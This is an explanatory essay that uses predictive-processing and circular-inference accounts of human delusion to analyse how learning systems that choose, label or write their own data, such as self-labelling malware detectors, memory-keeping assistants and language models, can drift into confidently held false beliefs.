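# What predictive processing accounts of human delusion suggest about runaway belief drift in learning agents

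## Delusions, precision and agents that choose their own data

Predictive processing is a family of neuroscience theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its picture of the world when a prediction fails. Over roughly the last decade, researchers have extended these theories to mental illness, including delusions. Their mathematics applies to any system that holds expectations and updates them on evidence, such as a computer program that learns. Some of these programs now choose, label or write part of the data they go on to learn from. A mistaken belief in such a program can therefore shape the evidence that should correct it, and several theories of delusion propose something similar about people.

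### Forming a belief and keeping it

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Paranoid delusions are the most common. Others are oddly specific, such as the Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026) defend the DSM-5's emphasis on fixity in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*. They point out that false beliefs are common, since people judge quickly by rough rules, and that many people have held beliefs as wrong as a disc-shaped world. A delusion differs from these ordinary errors because the person keeps it when the evidence turns against it.

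A theory of delusions has to explain both how the belief arises (formation) and what stops the person from revising it, often for years (maintenance). Theorists have mostly worked on formation. *Using machine learning to predict persecutory beliefs* draws on an earlier review that found 51 models of how delusions form. It extracts 357 proposed predictors from them, or 66 after removing repetitions, and excludes predictors that mainly concern maintenance.

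Lincoln and colleagues reviewed published models that offered at least a hypothesis about why delusions last, excluding work that dealt only with psychosis in general. They searched 1,656 peer-reviewed articles in December 2024 and updated the search in January 2026. They found 74 models, only two of which focused mainly on maintenance. Cognitive-behavioural models were the largest group (25), followed by Bayesian (18), neurobiological (11), motivational (8), associative-learning (6) and social ones (6). These counts come from the body of the review; those in its abstract add up to only 70.

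Many of the models rely on the same few ideas. Even a frightening explanation relieves confusion, and that relief reinforces the belief. Avoidance keeps the person away from experiences that would correct it. In several models, the belief also affects how the person interprets later experiences.

Lincoln and colleagues found no model with full empirical support, and none that satisfactorily explained what happens when a person with a delusion encounters contrary evidence. They also doubt that delusions persist only in people with a marked cognitive deficit, because healthy people cling to beliefs too. If ordinary learning can keep a false belief in place under the wrong conditions, an artificial learner could hold on to one without any fault in its code.

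### Prediction error and precision

In the 1860s Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the brain uses learned predictions to infer the causes of what it senses. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a modern form of that idea, predictive coding, in Bayesian terms. The prior is what a person believes before a piece of evidence arrives. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be under each hypothesis. Combining the two gives the posterior, which is what the person believes after the evidence arrives. The prediction error is the difference between what the person expected and what they observed.

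How far a prediction error moves a belief depends on precision. Precision is the inverse of variance, so it expresses how reliable the learner takes a signal or an expectation to be. When the prior and the observation both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the rule is short:

new mean = old mean + w × (observation − old mean)

w = observation precision / (observation precision + prior precision)

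The weight w is the learning rate, the fraction of the prediction error by which the belief moves. The new belief's precision is the sum of the two precisions that went into it.

Suppose someone expects the temperature outside to be 0 °C, with a precision of 4 (a standard deviation of half a degree). A cheap thermometer reads 10. If the thermometer's precision is 1 (a standard deviation of one degree), then w is 1/5, or 0.2, and the estimate moves to 2 degrees with a precision of 5. If the person wrongly assigns the thermometer a precision of 16, then w is 16/20, or 0.8, and the estimate moves to 8 degrees with a precision of 20.

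The second person is far too confident as well as too easily moved. If the original expectation was sound, the person who overrates the thermometer expects an average squared error of 0.05 (the inverse of 20) over many such readings, but the actual average is 0.65, thirteen times as much. Someone who never looked at the thermometer would average only 0.25. Under the simple Gaussian rule, a reading of 10 adds exactly as much confidence as a reading of 0.1, although most people would suspect an instrument that disagreed so wildly with a firm expectation.

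If the person now learns the thermometer's true precision but keeps the belief already formed, undoing the mistake takes much longer than making it. Suppose every later reading is 0. The first lowers the estimate from 8 to about 7.6, and it takes sixty readings to bring it back to 2. If the person instead keeps overrating the thermometer, a single reading of 0 lowers the estimate from 8 to 4.4. Giving too much weight to evidence therefore produces large errors, but it also produces beliefs that the next piece of evidence can overturn, and delusions are not so easily overturned. This is partly why researchers still dispute whether weak or strong priors underlie psychosis.

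Each step in the example applies correct arithmetic to a wrong setting. Sterzer and colleagues quote a similar point from an earlier paper by Rick Adams and others, that the inferences are optimal from the subject's own point of view and only an outsider calls them false. The theory describes the brain as more elaborate than a single thermometer, with a hierarchy that runs from concrete sensory features at the bottom to abstract beliefs further up. Precision can differ from level to level, and chemical messengers such as dopamine may signal it. A theory with so many adjustable parts can fit almost any symptom after the fact. *Predictive coding in psychopathology* raises the question of whether the theory supplies a mechanism or only a new metaphor for what clinicians already knew.

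A person can resolve a mismatch between a belief and an observation by changing either one. The person with the thermometer could move it into the shade or avoid looking at it. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both serve to improve the fit between a model and its observations. In *The nature of beliefs and believing*, Albarracin and Pitliya (2022) describe such an agent as choosing actions partly for the information they should bring and partly for the outcomes it prefers. Seeking information ordinarily helps correct errors. But Albarracin and Pitliya write that if a person's beliefs can no longer update flexibly, the person may consistently act to make observations match those beliefs. For example, someone who believes the neighbours are hostile and stays indoors will never meet a friendly one.

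### What "belief" means for a machine

By "belief", most people mean an attitude of taking the world to be a certain way. Albarracin and Pitliya also describe a thinner sense, in which a belief is just a probability attached to some state of affairs. The thinner sense is enough for a program. A machine's belief is the probability it assigns to a claim, as an observer infers it from the machine's outputs or choices. This definition leaves open whether the machine experiences anything.

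A model's stated beliefs can differ from its choices, though. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked several language models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics, had them debate another model, read long texts or research a topic, and then asked again. They also set tasks in which the choice of a software tool implied a stance. After debates, GPT-5's stated answers had shifted by 54.7 percent and its behaviour by 40.6 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated answers had shifted by 24.9 percent and its behaviour by 40.0 percent, so an auditor who only asked for its opinion would have missed much of the change. Most of these questions have no agreed answer, so the experiment shows that such beliefs move easily, but not whether they move away from the truth.

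"Delusion" also has a technical use in machine learning. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) uses it for an agent's mistake of treating its own actions as evidence about its task. For example, a program that has learned to continue records of expert behaviour guesses at an action, then treats the guess as if an expert who knew the answer had made it. The remedy is to treat actions as interventions, so that the program learns only from their effects. This fault is narrower than a clinical delusion, but both involve confusing what a learner produced with what it found out.

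### Three ways to make one's own data

Self-selected data is data whose content depends on the learner's present beliefs. An agent can get it by choosing what to observe, by labelling its own examples, or by writing records that it later reads. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) makes a similar division. It calls a learning agent self-evolving if the agent supplies at least one part of its own training loop, meaning the goals it practises on, the feedback on its attempts or the content of the updates. Some systems supply more than one. VisPlay, which learns to reason about images, writes its own questions about unlabelled images and uses a vote among its own answers as feedback. Jiang adds that the current model's involvement makes each round of learning depend on the one before. A frozen earlier copy in the same role doesn't create this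 dependence, although it still carries its original biases.

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, so the model used for approvals also determines which outcomes it will be trained on. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, constructed a small example in which this leads to severe error. Every applicant would repay, but nine in ten have the value −1 on some feature and the rest have +1. The model has one parameter, between zero and a fixed maximum, that sets how strongly +1 raises an applicant's score and −1 lowers it. The bank approves anyone who scores zero or more. With full information, retraining would set the parameter to zero and treat everyone alike. But if the parameter starts even slightly above zero, the bank approves only the +1 group, sees that all of them repay, and retrains the parameter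 to its maximum. The model then gives nine-tenths of applicants the lowest score it can produce, and the bank has no repayment records that contradict it.

That example is artificial, but the pattern is an old worry about deployed systems. Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled software that sends police to districts based on crimes police previously discovered there. Officers find more crime where they patrol more, so the software can keep sending them back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates. In their model, crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but do not remove it.

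Malware detectors often label their own training examples, because human analysts are too slow and too few to check every new file. The detector classifies the files, keeps its most confident labels, and retrains on them as if they were correct. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) calls the result "self-poisoning" when those labels are wrong. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that retrains this way, seemed successful until other researchers tested it on a realistic mix of harmless and malicious apps, and its performance suddenly collapsed. The confidence threshold plays the same role as precision in the Gaussian update, so an overconfident detector lets its errors into the training data at full weight.

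Self-labelling does not always end that way. Alam and colleagues set separate thresholds for harmless and malicious files, used a training method that makes the model's stated confidence more accurate, and kept the original human labels in the data at every monthly retraining. Their detector beat competing methods on five datasets. Malware also changes gradually, which helps because last month's model is still mostly right about this month's files. Language models that train on their own most frequent answer can lack that protection on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training rewards a wrong answer when it is the most frequent one, which makes the model more likely to give it again.

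A chat assistant with a memory writes records for itself. Anthropic gave all users of its assistant Claude a persistent memory in March 2026. Glennon's guide for Syracuse University, *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It*, explains that after each chat Claude extracts details such as the user's role and preferences and stores them as a running summary. If Claude wrongly infers from one question about drug doses that the user is a nurse, later chats start from that mistake. Answers pitched at a nurse may then draw out questions that a nurse might ask, which add more detail to the summary around the mistake. Users can inspect and edit this memory, but an agent working alone has no user to check its records. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports an experiment in which a store of records became 99 percent false without an attacker. After the initial step, the agent had written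 every false record itself, in good faith.

### Drift and lock-in

Belief drift occurs when a belief moves away from the truth without new outside evidence to justify the change. The condition about evidence is needed because even a learner that updates correctly will sometimes move the wrong way after an unlucky sample. Lock-in is the point after which a learner's usual stream of data no longer changes its belief. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more strictly, for irreversible entrenchment, and applies it mainly to populations of people and AI systems that learn from one another. The weaker sense is more useful for a single agent because it allows for the possibility that outside intervention could still correct the belief.

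Drift and lock-in can each occur without the other. A detector may get slowly worse for months while each batch of data still changes its outputs, and a learner that has found the right answer will also stop changing. In the lending example, both happen in one round of retraining. The bank stays locked in only while it keeps to its usual data. If it approved some of the refused applicants at random, their repayments would start to bring the parameter back down. To detect drift, an auditor therefore needs a test that the agent did not choose, which is why Jiang's definition of performance uses a fixed set of tasks outside the agent's control. Lock-in on a false belief also calls for an intervention, because a belief that has stopped changing looks the same from inside the loop whether it is true or false.

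## How a brain that distrusts its expectations could end in certainty

In the standard predictive coding account of delusions, the brain overestimates the precision, or reliability, of its sensory evidence relative to its expectations, so each prediction error moves its beliefs too far. Sterzer and colleagues call this the canonical account, and it is essentially a theory of weak priors. In support, they cite findings that visual illusions that depend on prior expectations work less well on people with psychosis. These people also have trouble following a smoothly moving target with their eyes, yet they track its unpredictable turns unusually well.

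### From coincidence to conviction

*A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* (Harding, Wolpe and colleagues, 2024) describes how this mistake could lead to a delusion. The process begins in the prodrome, the unsettled period before a full psychotic episode, when the person gives a lot of weight to small mismatches that most people would ignore. They start to notice patterns and coincidences, and everyday events feel full of meaning, a state psychiatrists call delusional mood. Their old picture of the world no longer seems valid, so they look for a new one. A high-level belief, such as that strangers are following them, then explains many odd events at once.

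Coincidences would stand out to a brain that overestimates the precision of its observations. Suppose someone has a firm expectation about how often strangers glance at them, and today's count is one standard deviation away from it. Chance alone produces a gap at least that large about one day in three. If the brain treats these observations as sixteen times more precise than they are, the same gap looks like four standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in 16,000 days. It would then be reasonable to look for an explanation.

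Delusional mood seems to require over-precise evidence as well as weak priors. In the simple Gaussian model, overrating the evidence and underrating the prior both make a belief move further, but someone with a vague prior should find fewer events surprising.

It is harder to explain why the new belief lasts, because a learner that overrates evidence should give up a false belief as easily as it adopted it. Sterzer and colleagues note that delusions are malleable in early psychosis but often highly fixed in chronic patients, so the theory requires priors to change from weak to strong as the illness progresses. Harding and colleagues add that some delusions arrive suddenly, as revelations, whereas predictive coding describes beliefs as forming through many small corrections. They quote a man with schizophrenia who wrote that such an idea "carries a sense of truth and certainty".

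### Strong beliefs above weak perceptions

One solution is that precision goes wrong in opposite directions at different levels of the brain's hierarchy. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that weak low-level expectations leave perception uncertain, and that the person compensates by relying more on abstract beliefs. For example, someone who can't make out the voices behind a wall might rely on the belief that the neighbours are plotting, and so hear their own name. The person then hears less evidence against the belief, because it has already shaped what they heard.

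Sterzer and colleagues cite research that links proneness to delusions with less use of prior beliefs in perceptual decisions, but not in cognitive ones. They also describe experiments with ketamine, a drug that disturbs prediction errors. The results suggest that these errors may strengthen an existing belief by prompting the brain to store it again. If other people seem unpredictable to someone with a delusion, their attempts to refute it may only look suspicious.

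A test of this idea has to measure expectations at more than one level. Haarsma, Knolle and colleagues (2020) did this in *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis*, using two auditory tasks to compare people with prodromal symptoms and people with a psychotic illness. In *Predictive processing accounts of psychosis*, Goodwin, Diederen and colleagues (2026) review recent experiments on conditions ranging from unusual experiences in people without an illness to schizophrenia. They try to reconcile "top-down" accounts, in which priors are too precise or sensations too noisy, with "bottom-up" accounts, in which priors are too noisy or sensations too precise.

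Individual experiments support different accounts. *Bayesian accounts of perceptual decisions in the nonclinical continuum of psychosis* reports greater imprecision in both top-down and bottom-up processes. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* finds that the first beliefs of psychosis-prone people are especially hard to change in a task where every piece of evidence is easy to see, and interprets this as support for strong priors. *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures* reports that explicit cues influenced expectations unusually strongly, while the influence of recent experience was altered at a lower level.

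These results are compatible with strong high-level priors and weak low-level ones. But the last three concern proneness to psychosis, and comparing groups can't show whether one person's priors grow stronger as a delusion develops. The preprint of *Predictive processing accounts of psychosis* therefore stresses the need for standardised tasks and for studies that follow people over time.

Harding and colleagues instead object that strong high-level priors may describe an established delusion but do not explain how a "hunger" for new explanations ends so abruptly. They make the same objection to the proposal that repeated failures of prediction lower the learning rate until the person ignores new evidence. They also worry that such additions let the predictive processing framework accommodate any result.

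### A separate explanation for every misfit

Erdmann and Mathys (2021), in *A generative framework for the study of delusions*, produce both the false belief and its persistence by changing one setting. Their simulated learner sorts observations into groups and assumes that each group has a single cause. It doesn't know in advance how many causes there are, so it can either stretch an existing explanation to cover a new observation or invent another. (The statistical name for this is a Dirichlet process mixture model.) The learner chooses between explanations with probabilities proportional to these scores:

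existing explanation: number of observations it already covers × likelihood of the new observation

new explanation: (α / m) × likelihood of the new observation

Here α is the learner's general readiness to assume new causes, and m is the number of new candidates it considers at a time. Erdmann and Mathys vary the expected precision of explanations, meaning how closely the learner expects a good explanation to fit its observations.

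Suppose an established explanation covers 200 observations with a standard deviation of 1, and a new observation lands three standard deviations from the centre. The learner considers one new candidate explanation, centred exactly on the observation, and α is 1. If the candidate has a precision of 100, it makes the observation about 900 times as likely as the old explanation does. After accounting for the old explanation's 200 to 1 advantage, the candidate is favoured by 4.5 to 1. If the candidate has a precision of 1/100, it makes the observation only nine times as likely, so the observation will probably be assigned to the old explanation. An observation one standard deviation from the centre will probably be assigned to the old explanation in both cases. With high expected precision, then, the old explanation keeps only the observations that fit it well.

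Erdmann and Mathys ran a simulation with the same two values, 1/100 and 100. Both learners began with one central belief based on 200 observations, then received the same 50 new ones. The learner that expected loose explanations broadened its central belief to include many of the new observations. The learner that expected precise explanations made a separate small explanation for each observation that didn't fit its central belief. The content of that belief hardly changed, but the learner became more certain of it.

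One patient with Capgras delusion looked at photographs of a single model facing in different directions and took them for different, identical-looking women. In a simulation of this case, the low setting groups the photographs under one person and the high setting divides them among several. A man who believes an impostor has replaced his wife could deal with contrary evidence in the same way. He might decide that the impostor stole her ring and that someone told the impostor about the couple's past. Because he explains each piece of evidence separately, the evidence never adds up against his central belief.

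This answers the puzzle elegantly, because a learner that expects a very close fit will find ordinary variation surprising, as in delusional mood, and will also explain away whatever contradicts its main belief. But Erdmann and Mathys have not estimated this setting from anyone's behaviour. They say the usual laboratory tasks allow too narrow a range of responses to reveal it. The model also does not explain why delusions so often concern persecution or the person's own importance.

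### A fast guess that goes uncorrected

Harding and colleagues draw on hybrid predictive coding, a theory in which the brain reaches beliefs at two speeds. The slow process, iterative inference, adjusts a belief step by step until the prediction error stops falling. The fast process, amortised inference, uses a learned rule to go straight from an input to a belief. The slow process starts from this fast guess. Afterwards, the brain adjusts the learned rule to bring its next guess closer to the answer the slow process reached.

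They illustrate a fast guess with the problem "if 2x = 20, what is x?" Most people immediately answer 10 and may be baffled to hear that 0 also works, until someone points out that replacing the x with 0 turns "2x" into "20". They assume the problem is algebra so quickly that they don't notice the assumption.

A delusion could arise if the brain applies a fast guess in the wrong setting. A viewer who sees a bread knife in a drawer in a horror film immediately expects something terrible. In a friend's kitchen, the knowledge that friends' knives are harmless would ordinarily override the same guess, but if the prodrome has weakened that knowledge, the guess may persist. Fast guesses can also be about abstract things, such as another person's intentions, and still arrive as quickly as perceptions, which would explain why some delusions feel like plain facts. Harding and colleagues compare this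 to coming home to a smashed front door and scattered belongings and simply seeing that there has been a burglary.

Repetition could then make the belief permanent. Suppose you make a mistake in a presentation and a colleague smiles. The smile might be friendly or gloating, and you can't observe anything else that would tell you which. If the slow process wrongly settles on gloating, the fast rule learns to start there. At the next ambiguous smile, the slow process begins close to the wrong answer, stops there because it fits well enough, and trains the fast rule on it again. Each step of the slow process may be working normally, but the process is stuck in a local minimum, an answer that fits better than similar ones but worse than a more distant one.

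This account best explains the sudden change from doubt to certainty. It is less convincing where the evidence is clear, because a poor fast guess should produce large prediction errors and bring the slow process back. A wedding ring engraved with the right initials, for example, is harder to dismiss than a smile that can fit two explanations equally well. Harding and colleagues call their proposal preliminary and conceptual. When they wrote, nobody had formally modelled delusions in the hybrid framework, and the framework has no "library" of fast rules for the brain to choose wrongly from.

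### A network that learns to skip its own reasoning

The hybrid theory itself does exist as a computer program. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Predictive Coding*, trained a small network on images of handwritten digits. One set of connections predicts the image from the digit, and inverting those predictions takes many slow steps. Another set guesses the digit from the image in a single pass. After each image, the fast connections learn from this error:

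error of the fast guess = belief after the slow steps − fast guess

The fast pass caught up with the slow process in accuracy but could not do better, because it learned from the slow process. The network used fewer slow steps as training went on, and eventually reached its full accuracy without any. Tschantz and colleagues then trained another network on roughly half of the digits and switched it to the others. The number of slow steps fell towards zero on the familiar digits, then rose sharply on the new ones.

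This network was well protected against drift because Tschantz and colleagues fixed its top layer to the correct digit during training, which always gave the slow process an outside answer. Without those labels, the network could in principle fail as Harding and colleagues describe. It stops taking slow steps once its prediction error falls below a threshold, but that error measures how well a belief fits the image, and a false belief can fit well. If a badly written 4 looked enough like a 9, the network might settle on "9" after a few steps and learn to produce that answer sooner next time. Language models that train on their own majority answers also lack outside labels.

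The number of slow steps is therefore a useful sign of novelty but a poor sign of error, because a network that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will take as few steps as one that has learned the truth.

### Confident errors in language models

Language models can also be confidently wrong. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a delusion if the model is more confident in it than it is, on average, in its correct answers. They estimated confidence in several ways, including the probability of the words in the answer, the agreement between repeated answers, and the probability the model gave to its answer being true. The table gives results for TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The last three columns show the percentage of wrong answers that counted as delusions under each measure.

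| Model | Wrong answers, % of all | Word probability | Agreement | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8 | 25.5 | 20.1 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4 | 32.2 | 53.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7 | 23.4 | 41.9 | 71.9 |

The larger models made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes were confident. These models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The threshold is also lower than readers might expect from the word "delusion", since it is only an average and many correct answers fall on either side. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, wrong answers would cross the threshold as often as correct ones.

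Xu and colleagues found that models asked to reconsider their answers were more likely to repeat confident errors than other errors. Fine-tuning models to reply "I don't know" also removed fewer of the confident errors. But outside evidence reduced both kinds by about two thirds. When Llama-3.1-8B could read twenty relevant passages before answering, confident errors fell from 7.3 to 2.6 percent of all answers, and other errors fell from 21.5 to 6.9 percent. On this test, then, the models' confident errors, unlike clinical delusions, were no more resistant to contrary evidence than their ordinary ones.

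Votes by other models were less effective against confident errors than against other errors. The most lenient version, which kept an answer if one of three other models accepted it, cut Llama's confident errors by 41 percent and its other errors by 64.5 percent. Several models may have learned the same mistakes from similar text, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

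Ordinary training often causes confident errors. Xu and colleagues taught models facts about fictional entities and mixed in false answers. Confident errors increased faster when the false answers agreed with one another than when they were scattered. Some confident errors appeared even without added falsehoods, apparently because the models confused similar questions. Removing the most similar training examples reduced confident errors from 0.7 to 0.1 percent of answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. These errors can all arise without a model learning from its own output.

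A model can also be confident in a wrong answer while still knowing the right one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked models each question six times and kept those a model answered correctly every time. They then changed the surrounding prompt in harmless ways, for example by adding a request for accuracy. The models now got between 3 and 14 percent of these questions wrong, although the original prompt still produced the right answers. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox after a request to be truthful. With everyday prompts, models made between 9 and 43 percent of such errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure.

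Simhi and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, made confidence a worse guide to correctness. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a certainty of at least 0.9.

### Comparing confidence with outside answers

A learner is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. To check this, an auditor needs questions whose answers come from somewhere other than the learner's own labels or records. The simplest measure is:

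calibration gap = average confidence − accuracy

The auditor should calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model answers 900 familiar questions with 95 percent confidence and 97 percent accuracy, and 100 unfamiliar ones with 90 percent confidence and 50 percent accuracy. The overall gap is about 2 percentage points, but the gap on the unfamiliar questions is 40. A learner that relies on fast guesses could easily produce this pattern, because a guess that works on familiar inputs may be badly wrong on new ones.

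The measure of familiarity should not depend on whether the model answered correctly. Simhi and colleagues asked each question six times, which is a good way to find out what a model knows, but it would be useless here because accuracy on the "unknown" questions would be zero by definition. Similarity to the training data is a better criterion. In a network like the one Tschantz and colleagues built, the auditor could also use the number of slow steps.

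A single test of this kind detects overconfidence but not drift. A model that gives a wrong answer 95 percent probability in both January and June is overconfident, but its belief has not drifted. If another model gives the right answer 90 percent probability in January and 60 percent in June, without new outside evidence, its belief has drifted even though it still answers correctly. To catch both problems, the auditor has to ask the same questions before and after each round of learning and record both the probability of the true answer and the calibration gap. If the fast guess is training itself on a mistake, the probability of the true answer on familiar questions should fall while the model's confidence stays high.

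## Counting the same evidence more than once

Circular inference is the mistake of counting one piece of evidence several times because it keeps returning in different forms. Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève proposed in 2013 that this happens in the brains of people with schizophrenia. Like predictive coding, their theory describes a hierarchy with signals travelling in both directions. But it attributes overconfidence mainly to this repeated counting, whereas the canonical predictive coding account attributes it to a wrong estimate of precision.

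### How a signal returns as evidence

Suppose you hear a faint noise at night and suspect a burglar. The suspicion makes you expect a burglar, which is harmless as long as your brain keeps track of the fact that the expectation came from the noise. If your brain treats the expectation as something it already knew, it counts the noise twice. Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, call this an ascending loop, in which sensory evidence travels up the brain's hierarchy, comes back down as a prediction and is mistaken for prior knowledge. In a descending loop, an expectation travels down, comes back up and is mistaken for sensory evidence.

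Most of the brain's long-range connections are excitatory, so signals could easily circulate this way. Inhibition normally cancels whatever part of a signal is predictable. According to the theory, this inhibition is too weak in schizophrenia.

The effect is easiest to calculate in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability / (1 − probability))

A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and the effects of independent pieces of evidence on the log-odds add up. Someone who starts undecided and receives evidence that adds 1 should be 73 percent confident. If they count that evidence three times, they reach log-odds of 3, or 95 percent confidence.

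Overcounting evidence, like overrating it, doesn't by itself explain why delusions last. A person who also counts contrary evidence worth 1 three times returns to 50 percent confidence, but one who counts it only once is still at 88 percent. So to sustain a false belief, a person has to count the evidence for it more often than the evidence against it.

### Baskets and lakes

Jardri and colleagues tested the theory with the Fisher task, in which a fisher has caught a red fish and the participant judges which of two lakes it came from. The participant first sees two baskets for one second. Their relative sizes show how much the fisher prefers each lake, which serves as the prior. The baskets then disappear and the two lakes appear, each with 50 red and black fish in opposite proportions, such as 80 percent red on the left and 20 percent on the right. These proportions are the sensory evidence.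 The participant answers by clicking on a curved scale that runs from certainty about the left lake to certainty about the right.

Twenty-five patients with schizophrenia and 25 healthy controls of similar age, gender and education each completed 240 trials. The patients were more confident overall. When one lake held all the red fish, the baskets were irrelevant and the controls ignored them, but the patients' answers still depended on them.

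Jardri and colleagues fitted three models to the answers. In log-odds, they are:

simple Bayes: confidence = fish + baskets

weighted Bayes: confidence = T(fish) + T(baskets)

circular inference: confidence = T(fish + echo) + T(baskets + echo)

echo = T(a × fish) + T(d × baskets)

T discounts each source according to how much the participant trusts it. For example, if a participant thinks the baskets are right nine times in ten, the baskets can never raise their confidence above 90 percent. The numbers a and d give the strength of the ascending and descending loops. If the participant fully trusts each source, the baskets are equal and a is 1, the echo is as large as the original evidence and is added twice, so the evidence from the fish is counted three times.

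In the weighted model, a person can underreact to evidence but never overreact. If 60 percent of the fish in one lake are red and the baskets are equal, even a person who fully trusts the evidence is only 60 percent confident that a red fish came from that lake. Counting that fish three times raises the confidence to 77 percent. When the lakes differed only slightly, the patients' confidence rose far too steeply for the weighted model to explain at any level of trust.

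Circular inference fitted the data best by a wide margin. It scored 1,220 on the Bayesian information criterion, against 5,293 for weighted Bayes and 8,464 for simple Bayes. Lower scores are better, and the criterion penalises extra parameters. Circular inference also fitted best among the controls alone, so some overcounting seems to be normal.

Ascending loops were much stronger in the patients, while descending loops did not differ between the groups. The patients also trusted the fish slightly more and the baskets much less. Poor memory for the baskets may explain part of the lower trust in them, because that trust, unlike the loop strengths, correlated with working memory.

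Patients with stronger ascending loops had more severe delusions (a correlation of 0.61) and hallucinations (0.47). Stronger descending loops were correlated with negative symptoms overall (0.51), such as emotional withdrawal, and the strength of both loops was correlated with disorganised thinking. The sample was only 25 people, so an observed correlation of 0.47 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Each trial also posed a new problem, so the task measured how confident people became, not whether they clung to an answer.

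### Which findings held up

*Taking others into account* (2021) supplies the missing imbalance between evidence for and against a belief. In the study, 35 patients and 40 controls guessed the colour of the next marble from a jar. They saw their own sample of marbles and the guesses of four other people, who had each seen a different sample. Circular inference again fitted the results best. The patients overcounted what they had seen themselves and gave too little weight to the other people's guesses. Someone who reasons like this could become convinced by a few odd experiences and then dismiss anyone who corrects them.

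The links with particular symptoms have been less consistent across studies. In *Taking others into account*, overcounting direct experience was associated with most of the negative symptoms as well as psychotic ones, whereas Jardri and colleagues had connected negative symptoms with descending loops. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) gave patients hints before showing them blurred images. Their conference poster, *fMRI study reveals enhanced top-down and bottom-up processes in schizophrenia*, also reported stronger bottom-up processing in patients with more negative symptoms.

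Some evidence supports the proposed biology. *Functional connectivity and glutamate levels of the medial prefrontal cortex in schizotypy* (2023) compared 18 people with many psychosis-like traits to 18 with few. Sensory overcounting in the Fisher task was related to connectivity in the medial prefrontal cortex and to levels there of glutamate, an excitatory chemical messenger.

The most serious doubts come from an online version of the task. Angeletos Chrysaitis, Jardri and colleagues (2021), in *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits*, tested 176 people, including 21 with a self-reported autism diagnosis. Loop models again fitted best, but loop strength was unrelated to autism or to scores on a questionnaire about delusional ideas. Few participants had high delusion scores, so the study is weak evidence against a link in patients.

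Angeletos Chrysaitis and colleagues tested their method by simulating participants with known loop strengths and then estimating those strengths from the simulated answers. The estimated and true strengths correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71, though the estimates of the trust settings were almost perfect. Their shorter task, with 130 trials, may have made the loop estimates worse. In their best model, the fish and the baskets each echo separately and never mix, but a person who exaggerates small differences on the scale would give much the same answers. Mixing is better evidence of a loop, and in a reanalysis of the 2017 data it appeared mostly in the patients.

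### Several reports from one source

A language model can make the same mistake when it reads several documents derived from one original. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test with an exact right answer. Two sources each issued three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Every report was 65 percent reliable, but reports from the same source ranged from independent to identical, and the prompt included their degree of dependence. The table shows how far three agreeing reports from one source should move a reader who starts undecided.

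| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Correct confidence, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65 |

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases with independent reports, and their answers got worse because they discarded good evidence. Shao and colleagues found that the instruction also hurt Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were independent but helped when they were copies, which would be expected if Haiku had been overcounting the copies.

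An agent that asks a copy of itself to check its work has a harder problem, since the two are likely to make the same mistakes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive how much a checker's answer should count. It should multiply the odds of that answer, against any one alternative, by:

r / ((1 − r) × s)

Here r is the checker's reliability and s is the share of its errors that give this answer. Suppose a model calculates 4 × 28 + 15 as 137, when the answer is 127, and a checker that is right 80 percent of the time agrees. If the checker's errors are spread evenly over a hundred wrong answers, its agreement should multiply the odds of 137 by 400. If half of its errors are 137, the factor is only 8. If the checker also tends to make errors on the same questions as the model, even 8 is too high.

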